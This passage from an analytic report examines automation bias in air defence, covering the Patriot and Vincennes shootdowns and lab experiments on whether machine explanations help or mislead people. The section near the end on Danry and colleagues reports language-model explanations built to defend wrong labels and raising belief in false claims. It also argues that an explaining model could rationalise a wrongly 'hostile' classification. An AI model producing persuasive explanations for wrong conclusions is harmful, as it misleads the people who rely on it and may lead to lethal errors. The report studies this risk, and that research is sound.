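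If the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did have to approve the launch, the accident is a stronger warning about an explanation-only role, because it would mean that a person with the power to withhold approval still accepted a wrong label.

In response to the accidents, the Army now teaches crews to question the system so they can confirm or reject its classification of a track. However, Hawley reports that similar incidents still occurred in later tests, especially when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not trained for. The Army had not lengthened training much, so these tests do not show whether questioning the system would work with better-prepared crews.

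### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that both civilian and military aircraft used. The ship carried Aegis, a system that links radar, computers and missiles. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The decision to fire came only four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar.

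The Vincennes' displays showed the correct data. The airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian corridor, but the crew concluded that it was descending toward the ship at the speed of a fighter. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported these findings from the Navy's investigation of the shootdown, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty.

Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the public much of this mistaken account in the first official statements. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* later compared those statements with Fogarty's findings.

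| | First official account | Fogarty's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | More than 500 miles per hour | 400 to 475 miles per hour |
| Altitude | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
| Flight path | Outside the usual air corridor | Inside the corridor |

The first account describes an attack convincingly because its details are consistent with each other. All three details were wrong, but none would have given an officer who heard the account a reason to doubt the others.

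A change of track number may have caused the report that the aircraft was descending. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of air defense systems from the University of Southern Denmark and the campaign group Drone Wars UK, describes the change. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as number 4474. Aegis then changed the number to 4131, to match the one used by another American ship, the USS Sides, but the captain did not know this. The old number went to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier, so anyone who asked about 4474 would have received correct information about the Navy aircraft, not the airliner. Ding considers this explanation possible but unproven and gives another, that crew members mistook the shrinking distance to the airliner for a falling altitude.

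Either way, the captain decided based on what others told him. The officer responsible for air defense could have checked the display to see whether the aircraft was descending, as reported, but did not. The ship had also sent the airliner several warnings, and crew members took its silence as a sign of hostility, although its pilot was probably not listening on those channels. The silence was consistent with either an airliner or a warplane, as it is in the invented case, where the aircraft also fails to answer.

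The crew's expectation of an attack may have mattered too. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit the USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors after its captain chose not to fire. The Navy then gave its captains more freedom to shoot. The Sides, which received the same radar data as the Vincennes through a data link, did not fire on the airliner, and its captain thought the plane was not behaving like a combat aircraft. The difference may reflect what each crew expected, but the two ships also had different equipment, and the Vincennes was in the middle of a battle.

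Bode and Watts cite the Navy's investigation, which found that Aegis worked as designed but could not determine an aircraft's type, which took human judgment. Aegis displayed the plane's climb but did not identify it as an airliner. Kahn and colleagues overstate what Aegis did when they write that it "identified" the plane as a civilian aircraft climbing after takeoff, and that the crew failed to recognize this.

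This correction changes what the case is evidence for. The crew misread or mixed up correct data while trying to work out for themselves what the plane was. Aegis had not labeled it civilian, so they did not reject a correct verdict from a machine, which would have looked like algorithm aversion. The mistake was in the crew's spoken summary of the display to the captain, and a model limited to explanation would have the same role of summarizing the data for him.

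### Similar machines in the Army and the Navy

Kahn and colleagues use Patriot and Aegis to show how two organizations can run similar machines differently. Both systems can identify tracks automatically or let people do it by hand, and both have a mode that fires at any threat meeting set conditions unless a person intervenes.

The Army relied more on automation than the Navy did. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, on the grounds that a ballistic missile leaves very little time for decisions. Its training emphasized what critics called "rote drills" over judgment. On the Navy's Aegis ships, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might well be faulty.

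The same manual shows that distrust of a machine does not always make people cautious. It advised sailors who got no correct IFF reply to send aircraft to look at the contact, but added that if time was short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A sailor who followed this advice would doubt the equipment and still treat the lack of a correct reply as a sign of an enemy.

The comparison cannot show which approach is safer, because it covers two services and a handful of accidents 15 years apart, with different threats and different rules for opening fire. But the service that kept more of the judgment with people still killed 290 civilians. Kahn and colleagues conclude that a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident, and that each organization has to match its training and rules to what its machine can do.

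The same explanation from an explanation-only model could therefore affect units differently. A crew with orders to engage early might take it as confirmation, while a crew with a habit of checking might test its claims.

### The case for blaming the design

Ding argues that investigators focused too much on the final minutes, and that many of the important mistakes happened years earlier, when contractors designed the software with little input from the people who would use it. Military software usually went through a "waterfall" process, in which developers settle the requirements first, then design, build and test the system in order. Operators tried it near the end, when changes were expensive.

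The Aegis display on the Vincennes, for example, did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to compare altitudes from different moments in their heads or on paper, during combat. Aegis also did not alert operators when it changed a track number. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had served on ships with earlier systems and argued fiercely for a climb and descent indicator. The Navy's main chance to comment on the software requirements was a single meeting of a few hours.

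Tests did little to reveal such problems. Government auditors found that crews in Aegis trials could guess when mock attacks would come and from which direction. The auditors did their interviews before the shootdown, so hindsight could not have shaped the answers. By contrast, the official investigation of the shootdown mentioned the captain more than 70 times in 153 pages and never mentioned RCA.

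Ding makes a similar argument about Patriot. Tests had shown that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or included it in operator training. The false track that led to the loss of the F/A-18 was harder to foresee. It could arise when Patriot radars worked close together and followed the same aircraft. The Army Research Laboratory began its inquiry by asking why operators were not alert enough and ended by examining 20 years of Patriot's development.

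An earlier Patriot failure followed the same pattern. In 1991 a Scud missile hit a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers because a timing error had built up in a Patriot computer that had been running for a long time. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they did not treat it as urgent because they assumed crews would restart the computer more often.

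This evidence makes it hard to blame the crews alone, but it is less convincing as a general theory of accidents. The same process produced most military software of the period, including systems that never shot down a friendly or civilian aircraft, so it cannot by itself explain why these accidents happened when they did. Ding's one example of the better method is a flight-planning program that helped the US Air Force evacuate Kabul in 2021. Its developers fixed it within hours with help from its users, but planning flights is a very different task from identifying targets. Ding also accepts that each accident had several overlapping causes, including inexperienced crews.

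The missing climb indicator resembles the missing thunderstorm in the invented case. Aegis gave the altitude correctly, but the crew had to do arithmetic to learn what they most needed to know, which was whether the aircraft was climbing. Somebody had decided long before which facts would be easy to see. The designers of an explaining model make the same kind of decision when they choose its instructions, data and training examples, and the officer on duty cannot undo it.

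### How much time there is to read

Bode and Watts looked beyond individual accidents and cataloged 28 air defense systems that at least 60 states have operated. They argue that automation has gradually reduced the crew's role in targeting until human control means very little in some situations. In automatic mode, several short-range systems reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to firing at it, and Russia's longer-range S-400 takes nine or ten.

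The catalog draws on public sources, including manufacturers' brochures, and Bode and Watts describe its entries as indicative. Even so, the reported times limit what an explanation can do, because nobody can read three sentences, compare them with a radar picture and abort a launch in six seconds. With such systems, a model could explain a situation before the crew turns on automatic mode, or explain a launch afterwards, but it could not inform the decision to fire.

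Bode and Watts say that to have meaningful control over a particular attack, a person must understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, understand the situation, and be able to scrutinize the system's choice instead of trusting it too much. A good explanation could support both kinds of understanding, but its effect on scrutiny is harder to predict.

Some upgrades help crews without explaining anything. The French manufacturer Thales added an infrared camera to its Crotale system and says operators can now see whether a radar blip is an aircraft or a toy drone. This is a manufacturer's claim, but a picture of the object does at least give operators new evidence.

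### Where an explanation could have changed the outcome

These crews had no written explanations, so their accidents cannot show how people respond to such explanations. The accident record is also a poor guide to how often people catch a machine's mistakes. Researchers measure this with the error recovery rate, the share of wrong machine answers that a person rejects and replaces with the correct answer. Accident investigators mostly study wrong labels that ended in a shootdown, not those that a crew dismissed. Pilots in 2003 feared Patriot because its radars locked on to them so often. Nearly all of those lock-ons ended without a launch, but that does not show how many a person stopped.

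The accidents can show what an explanation would have had to contain, and when. In the Tornado case, the battery's crew would have needed it in the minute after the symbol appeared. A model that faithfully explained the label would have reported that the object was descending toward the battery and had not answered an IFF request. Both statements were true and favored firing. To help, the model would also have had to report that the criteria for the label were not specific to Iraq, that the battery lacked one set of IFF codes, and that the radar had followed the object before its descent.

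Even then, a crew trained to engage early might have fired. The time spent reading the explanation could have saved the Tornado, because the computer would probably have changed the label in the meantime. If a real missile had been coming, the same delay could have killed the crew. A fluent but wrong explanation would have been worse, because naming a particular type of missile would have made a broad match look like a precise identification.

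The F/A-18 shootdown is the best case for explanation. Just before the order to the launchers, a one-sentence warning could have prevented the shot: "Any launcher you bring to ready will fire at this track immediately." The warning contains no recommendation. An ordinary program could display it without a language model, because it concerns the system's own settings, which software can check exactly. A detailed but false account of the incoming missile would have mattered less at that moment, because the director did not mean to fire yet, but seconds later it could have discouraged the director from aborting the interceptor.

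The captain of the Vincennes most needed an explanation when he heard that the aircraft was descending. A message that the plane from Bandar Abbas was climbing would have contradicted the crew's account. But a model would have had to match the question to the right plane. If the track number had indeed changed and an officer had asked about 4474, a model working from the current data could have answered that the aircraft was descending. That would have been true of the Navy plane landing on its carrier, but it would have reinforced the crew's mistaken belief that the airliner was descending.

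Verbal warnings may have shaped how a crew read its radar in a later accident. In January 2020, an Iranian crew with a Russian-made Tor-M1 system shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176 people. Bode and Watts quote an Iranian commander who said that the air defense network had told crews several times that cruise missiles were coming. The crew could not reach its superiors for permission and had about ten seconds to interpret what it saw. The commander had a reason to make the mistake seem understandable, and it is unclear which mode the system was in. But if the account is right, the crew had an explanation for the blip before the airliner appeared on the radar. A language model that wrote accurate briefings at the start of a shift could also give a crew such an explanation, hours before anyone asked the model about a particular track.

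## Experiments comparing machines that inform with machines that recommend

Limiting a machine to explanation assumes, in part, that people cope better with its mistakes when it only informs them than when it also recommends a choice. Laboratory experiments can test this assumption. Researchers can give some people information about a target and others a recommendation, and can decide in advance when the machine will be wrong. Accident investigators cannot make this comparison, because they cannot rerun a shootdown with a different display.

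### Status information and recommendations

Crocoll and Coury (1990), in *Status or Recommendation*, asked people to identify aircraft with the help of an imperfect decision aid. Some participants received status information about each aircraft and had to work out its identity themselves, while others received a recommended identification. The aid's mistakes hurt performance more among those who received recommendations, probably because people with status information still had to reason their way to an answer and so had a chance to notice that something did not fit.

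*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) used a task closer to fire control. Eighteen participants decided which friendly unit should engage which enemy unit. In one version, the computer listed the possible pairings with relevant data, such as distances. In three other versions, it recommended pairings by ranking them all, showing only its top three, or showing only its top choice. The computer was right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other.

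People were faster with the computer's help than without it when the computer was right. When the 80% reliable computer was wrong, all three versions that ranked or chose options reduced people's accuracy more than the version that only listed information. When the 60% reliable computer was wrong, both kinds of help reduced accuracy. Rovira and colleagues advised designers who cannot guarantee fully reliable recommendations to provide information instead, or tools for inspecting the raw data.

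This finding is good evidence for the limit set by the explanation-only role, which forbids ranking options, narrowing them or choosing one. It is also more relevant to misleading explanations than the 2014 meta-analysis on the lumberjack effect, because the machine here kept working and gave wrong output, while the meta-analysis mainly measured how people coped after they lost the machine's help. But the sample was small, and informing had a clear advantage only when the machine was fairly reliable.

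The information in these experiments also differed from what a language model would write. A list of distances has a fixed format, so a missing entry leaves a visible gap, but a paragraph about an aircraft can omit a thunderstorm without showing that anything is missing. The results therefore support displays of data over recommendations, and they support written explanations only to the extent that people can use them as they use those displays.

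### Wrong instructions and missing alerts

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both kinds of automation bias error in a simulated flight. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in more detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also watched gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the other instruments were always right.

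The aid handled 88 of 100 events correctly, gave no instruction on six and gave a wrong instruction on the other six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that students with the aid missed 41% of the events on which it gave no instruction, while students without it missed only 3% of the same events. The article also reports that students followed the aid's wrong instructions about 65% of the time, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

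Skitka reports that over all 100 events, students with the aid averaged 88.7 correct responses, against 83.7 for students without it. The abstract of the 1999 article says that people without the aid outperformed people with it, but this is true only of the events on which the aid failed. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled well and about six fewer on the other 12. If students had behaved the same way with a worse aid, it would have stopped helping once it failed on about one event in five. That figure is rough, because people would probably rely less on an aid that failed so often.

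On average, the students thought that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. They followed wrong instructions despite underestimating the aid's accuracy, so an officer who says that the classifier often makes mistakes may still go along with its next mistake.

Another experiment in the same report tested four remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member did not reduce errors, and neither did telling students they must check every instruction or adding the word "Verify" to each one. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error followed fewer wrong instructions, an average of 2.6 out of six compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. The teaching had no effect on how many events they missed when the aid was silent.

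These experiments do not directly compare informing with instructing, because the aid did both. The 65% error rate concerns instructions, which the explanation-only role forbids, but the 41% rate concerns omissions, which a model that only explains can also make. In the air defense case, an officer who is never told about the thunderstorm is in much the same position as a student whose aid did not mention a gauge.

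Professionals make such errors too, and a machine can cause them without giving an instruction. Aviation Today describes trials in which an alerting system falsely announced an engine fire to pilots on a simulated flight. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, yet virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. Afterwards they wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

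The message "engine fire" is information, but it may have worked like a recommendation because pilots learn a standard response to a fire, so accepting the diagnosis almost settles what they do next. A battery's rules can tie a hostile label to firing in the same way. In the experiments with status information, people still had to draw a conclusion from the data. A message that contains the conclusion leaves them less to do, whether or not it is phrased as advice.

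### A military task with 9,000 people

Those experiments used small samples, mostly of students. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers.

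Respondents looked at pictures of airplanes and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They began with five untimed practice rounds, in which they learned whether their answers were right. In the ten rounds that followed, they had either 10 or 7 seconds to answer, and parts of the airplane were hidden. After each answer, most respondents saw a second opinion from a teammate, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep their answer or switch. In about one round in nine, no second opinion arrived and the first answer stood.

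The researchers also varied how they described the teammate. Half the time they said it had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task, and half the time they said it was still being tested and trained. They decided at random whether its advice was right or wrong, independently of the description.

Respondents switched answers in 23% of the rounds in which they could, but this understates how often they switched when the teammate disagreed with them. With two possible answers and advice chosen at random, the advice would contradict the first answer in about half of all rounds. If people rarely switched when the teammate agreed with them, they switched in nearly half of the disagreements.

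Several things affected how often people switched after advice from an AI.

| Factor | Effect on switching after AI advice |
|---|---|
| Harder rounds | Up 3.5 percentage points |
| AI described as extensively tested | Up 1.7 percentage points |
| Each extra correct answer in practice | Down 1.1 percentage points |
| Background in AI, from lowest to highest | From 20% up to 25%, then down to 16% |

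The last row gives the study's main result. "Background" combines knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this reading, people with no background distrust AI, people with some background trust it too much, and people with the most background know its limits.

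The switching rate alone cannot establish that, because the 23% includes switches toward both right and wrong advice. The fall from 25% to 16% might mean that people with the most background in AI rejected more bad advice, or that they rejected more advice of every kind. A separate analysis gives some support to the first reading, at least for respondents who had done poorly in practice. When they switched after AI advice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than created one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

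The teammate in this study gave the label "friendly" or "enemy" and did not recommend an action. In the air defense case, the classifier supplies that label, which is not a recommendation to fire. Crocoll and Coury's recommendations were also identifications. The explanation-only role keeps a language model from choosing such labels, but the officer still sees "hostile, 0.87" from the classifier. These experiments are therefore relevant to the decision the officer makes before reading any explanation.

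### Separating bias from aversion

Lauren Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin later gave the same task to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They counted switches and also compared each one with the correct answer, which they could do because the cadets answered before seeing any advice. The first answer and the advice can combine in four ways, and they differ in only two.

| First answer | AI's advice | Respondent keeps the answer | Respondent switches |
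|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correctly rejects bad advice | Automation bias |
| Wrong | Right | Algorithm aversion | Correctly uses good advice |
| Right | Right | No disagreement to resolve | Switches against the advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | The AI confirms the mistake | Switches against the advice |

Someone who distrusts all of the AI's advice would score well when it is wrong and badly when it is right, and someone who follows all of it would do the reverse. Someone who uses the AI well switches when the advice is right and keeps their own answer when it is wrong. Readers can distinguish these people using the two disagreement rows, but not using a simple count of switches.

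Kahn and colleagues used only the five easier rounds for this comparison, because in those rounds respondents could check the advice by comparing the wing taper, wing tips and tail in the picture with a guide. In the harder rounds, the picture hid one of these three identifying features entirely, so respondents could not check the advice against what they saw.

The design does not capture errors of omission. The airplane was always on the screen and respondents always had to answer, so the experiment could not test whether they would miss an enemy aircraft that the AI failed to mention. The design also treats the bottom row of the table as harmless, because a person who started with a wrong answer and kept it did not count as switching. In practice, such false confirmation can be dangerous. The officers on the Vincennes had already formed a mistaken view of the airliner, and a machine that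 agreed with them would have made that view harder to correct.

### Cadets and similar members of the public

The researchers emailed 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course in May 2025, and 236 completed the survey. The median time was 12 minutes, and the reward was a bonus worth 0.1% of the course grade. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier nine-country survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

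Cadets switched less often than the public. The study's summary tables give rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, while the main discussion of switching gives 6.5% and 11.6% without explaining the difference. In both sets, cadets switched a little over half as often as the public, so that comparison is more reliable than either set of figures.

The gap between cadets and the public was larger when the AI was wrong. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes toward it, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets switched to the wrong answer 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the public 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%). In the underlying logistic regression, the coefficient for being a cadet was −0.937 (standard error 0.371). Cadets' odds of following wrong advice were therefore about 61% lower, though the true reduction could plausibly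 be from about 20% to 80%.

Much of this uncertainty comes from how few errors the cadets made. In the 516 easier rounds with AI advice, they followed wrong advice in 20 (3.9%). The public did so in 143 of 1,592 rounds (9.0%). These percentages are about half the adjusted ones because their totals include rounds in which the AI was right.

The study reports almost identical rates of algorithm aversion for cadets (44.4%) and the public (45.1%), and concludes that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The numbers do not support this conclusion well. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, the expected number of rounds with AI advice is about 524. The reported total of 516 is so close to this that it probably includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet.

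If about half of those rounds contained correct advice, the 229 cases labeled as aversion would mean that cadets rejected more than four-fifths of it. It is much more likely that most of these cadets had already given the right answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. The automation bias figures do not have this problem, because a person could commit that error only by abandoning a correct answer.

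### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI help explain the result, but accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets did know more about AI than the original 9,000 respondents. About 14% of the cadets answered both quiz questions on the subject correctly, compared with fewer than 1% of the original group. The cadets were also more skeptical. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than people, whereas the public leaned toward agreeing.

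A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognizing airplanes. In the practice rounds they were right 77% of the time, while the public sample was right 52% of the time. Someone who is nearly guessing is sensible to switch to the answer of a supposedly extensively tested AI, even if the advice turns out to be wrong, so the public sample's switching was not clearly a bias.

The gap between cadets and the public remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, which is evidence that skill isn't the whole explanation. But a score out of five is a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment may not remove all of the difference in skill between the groups. The public also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and more of the cadets were men (72% compared with 43%). A study that gave AI training to only some cadets would be a much better test of whether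 training caused the gap.

If skill is a large part of the answer, teaching officers how AI fails would help less than keeping them good at reading radar pictures without it. That would fit Bainbridge's concern that people who rely on a machine lose the skills they need to check it.

Cadets switched their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the teammate was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in training. The younger public sample switched about as often under both descriptions. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as evidence of good calibration, and outside the laboratory a well-tested system usually would deserve more trust. But the advice in the experiment was equally accurate under both descriptions, so the result can also be read as evidence that one sentence about the system, with no information about the airplane, swayed the cadets.

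This is the closest either survey comes to testing the effect of words. The sentence recommended nothing and would have been allowed in an explanation-only role. Regular statements from a language model about how thoroughly its classifier had been tested could have a similar effect, which would be harmful whenever the classifier was used in conditions the tests had not covered.

### How far the results carry over to an air defense crew

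The cadets worked under time pressure, with as little as seven seconds for each picture, but they did not face danger, fatigue or competing radio reports, and nobody would die if they were wrong. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed a missile was coming at them. Fear might make an officer quicker to accept a hostile label and slower to accept a friendly one, but in the survey neither kind of mistake had any consequences.

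The cadets also volunteered, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. Those who did may have been more careful or more interested in the subject than their classmates. None of them had spent months with the same system, and ten pictures gave them little chance to develop the habit of trust that Lee and See describe. They also answered as individuals, whereas in a real battery a commander may have ordered the crew to trust the system. Kahn and colleagues note that such orders could lead to the same errors even if the operator has no bias.

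The machines also differed in reliability. In the two surveys the advice was right only about half the time, and respondents did not learn whether it had been right. Skitka's aid was right far more often, and people followed most of its wrong instructions. A good military classifier would probably be closer in reliability to Skitka's aid. The 8.3% error rate for cadets is therefore a poor estimate of how often an experienced crew would follow a classifier that had been right all month.

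Neither survey gave a reason for the advice. Respondents read only the teammate's identification of the airplane as friendly or enemy and the sentence about testing. A reason such as "the wing tips are square" would have given a cadet something to check against the picture, and might have exposed a mistake. It might also have drawn the cadet's attention to the one feature that matched and away from two that did not.

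## Experiments that isolate what an explanation adds

Researchers can measure what an explanation adds by comparing people who see only a machine's answer with people who see the same answer and an explanation. Armed forces choose between much the same two conditions. In the air defense case, the officer sees "hostile, 0.87" either way, and the language model, if used, adds a three-sentence explanation.

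### More agreement, right or wrong

In early studies, people made more accurate decisions when a machine explained its advice, but this may have been only because they agreed with the machine more often. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the machines in these studies were much more accurate than the people, so anything that increased agreement, including blind trust, would have raised people's scores. In one study, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy alone and 74.6% with help, while the machine alone reached 87.0%.

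Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the machine were about equally good. In two tasks, participants decided whether reviews of beers or books were positive, with help from a machine that was right 84% of the time. In the third, they answered questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), an American exam in verbal reasoning, and the machine was right 65% of the time. Each condition had about 100 people. Some participants saw the machine's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a sentence or two written by a human expert for the LSAT.

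The explanations did not improve overall accuracy. On the beer reviews, people scored 89% with the confidence figure alone and 88% when the machine also explained its choice. On both the beer reviews and the LSAT, people with explanations did better when the machine was right but worse when it was wrong, and these effects offset each other in the overall score.

On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by about 5% when the machine was wrong. Most people could spot the machine's mistakes on these reviews unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants learned to rely on the machine less. Participants found out after every review whether they had answered correctly, but an air defense crew seldom gets feedback that quickly.

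### One decision in three stages

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 master's students visual puzzles in which eight panels follow a pattern and the solver picks the missing ninth from eight options. The students first answered alone and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw the machine's answer and could change their own. Finally, they saw an explanation and could change their answer again.

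In half of the experiment, the explanation was a few lines of text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. In the other half, it was a heatmap coloring the parts of the picture that most affected the answer from DCNet, a smaller image-analysis program. In each half, the same program produced both the answer and the explanation.

| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
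| Working alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the machine's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The machine's answer improved the students' accuracy (p < 0.001), and the explanation then made no detectable difference (p = 0.960). The students' confidence in their answers rose only after the explanation (p = 0.010).

Cohen and colleagues also checked, in 206 trials, whether opposite effects like those in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues had cancelled out in this flat average, and found no sign of them. When the machine was wrong, the students' accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. When it was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%, a difference of about three trials. But with only 27 students, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

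The staged design isolates the explanation's effect well, but it may understate that effect because the students had already answered twice by the last stage, while an officer would see the label and the explanation together. No comparison group answered a third time without an explanation, so some of the rise in confidence may have come from thinking about the puzzle for longer.

The students' initial confidence strongly influenced whether they followed the machine. When their first answer differed from the machine's, the least confident students switched to its answer 81.8% of the time, and the most confident did so 35.9% of the time. If this pattern holds for officers, an explanation that makes them surer of a label early on could also make them slower to give it up when contrary evidence arrives, though the experiment did not test this.

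### Visual puzzles and verbal arguments

Cohen and colleagues then ran two larger experiments in which each student saw only one kind of help. In the first, 100 students worked on ten hard puzzles of the same visual kind, in five groups of 20. One group had no help and another saw only the machine's answer. The other three groups each saw the answer plus one addition, which was a language model's explanation, a heatmap, or the probability the machine gave each option. The machine was right on six puzzles and wrong on four.

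Students without help solved 24.6% of the puzzles. All four kinds of help raised this to between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. But students with the language model's explanations rejected a wrong answer and found the right one 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for students who saw probabilities.

This gap barely affected the overall scores, because students with explanations agreed more often when the machine was right (84.2% compared with 75.8%). Their accuracy works out at about 57%, against 60.5% for the group with probabilities. Accuracy alone would have made the two kinds of help look almost equally safe.

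The differences in recovery among the four groups with help fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055), so they only weakly suggest that explanations make mistakes harder to notice. They could also have other causes, since the explanation group saw answers from Claude and the probability group saw answers from DCNet. The researchers also chose the puzzles separately for each group to get six right answers and four wrong ones, so one group may have faced more tempting mistakes. And a student who rightly distrusted the machine's answer still had to find the correct option among eight, which most students could not do alone.

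The verbal experiment had very different results. Eighty students, again in groups of 20, answered ten LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which got six of them right.

| What students saw | Accuracy | Agreed when the machine was right | Recovered when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
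| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

This is good evidence that a language model's explanation can improve decisions. Students who read one accepted more right answers and also caught more wrong ones, so the explanation did more than increase their trust. They were the only group to beat the machine's score of 60%, and they were more accurate than every other group by a statistically significant margin (p < 0.001). The evidence for recovery alone is less certain, because Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which looks like a copying error. Even with the best help, students left more than half of the machine's mistakes uncorrected.

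In the verbal experiment, the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to describe all four options and say how each related to the argument, so students could also read about the options it had rejected. In the visual experiment, Claude explained only the option it had chosen. An explanation like ChatGPT-5's for the air defense officer would discuss both possibilities, an airliner avoiding bad weather and an attacking aircraft.

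Cohen and colleagues caution that the two experiments also used different tasks, models and kinds of probabilities, so the researchers cannot tell which difference mattered. A written explanation is easier to compare with a written argument than with a picture. The probabilities were less useful in the verbal experiment because ChatGPT-5 often rated wrong answers as almost certain. The researchers required students to have good English but did not test it, so some may have benefited simply from reading a difficult text in plainer words.

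The expert explanations came from the earlier work by Bansal and colleagues, where they had worked no better than a confidence figure, and they did little better here.

### Reasons for a wrong answer

An explanation can do the most harm when the answer it supports is wrong. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. In their experiment, 589 people each rated 20 news headlines, some true and some false, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labeled the headline true or false, and people could revise their rating. About half of the participants saw only the label, and the others also saw a reason for it.

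GPT-3, a language model much weaker than current ones, wrote the explanations. For each headline, the researchers had it complete both "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because", so one explanation always defended the wrong label. For a false headline about an event called "Abort-a-Palooza", GPT-3 wrote that the healthcare organization Planned Parenthood had announced a national bus tour. The researchers kept only the better explanations, so the experiment shows the effect that persuasive explanations can have rather than the effect of typical ones.

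An earlier version, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), gives the sizes of the effects.

| | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a wrong label alone | Up 0.71 points | Down 1.72 points |
| Further effect of adding an explanation | Up 0.32 points | Down 0.72 points |

The wrong label caused most of the damage, and adding the explanation increased that damage by a little over 40%. Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. That comparison is weaker evidence of persuasive power, because honest explanations often agree with what people already think and so give them less reason to change their ratings.

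People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected against deceptive explanations. Those who said they knew more about a topic believed false headlines slightly more after reading one. However, when the stated facts would not have supported the label even if true, belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower than after a logically valid explanation. Readers can notice a gap in an argument from the text alone, but these participants had no sources to check the facts against.

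A military model that must explain a classifier's labels and may not dispute them has to look for reasons to support a label even when it is wrong. If the classifier wrongly labels an aircraft hostile, the instruction amounts to completing the sentence "This aircraft is hostile because". The model could therefore mislead an officer, even though nobody would instruct it to do so.

### Evidence beside the explanation

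*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations on people who could look at the sources. The 208 online participants assessed eight claims, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. A language model judged each claim true or false, and was right on half of them. Everyone could open two evidence documents in the same window. One group saw only the verdict and a certainty figure. A second group also read an explanation of the verdict, and a third also read an explanation of why the model was more or less certain.

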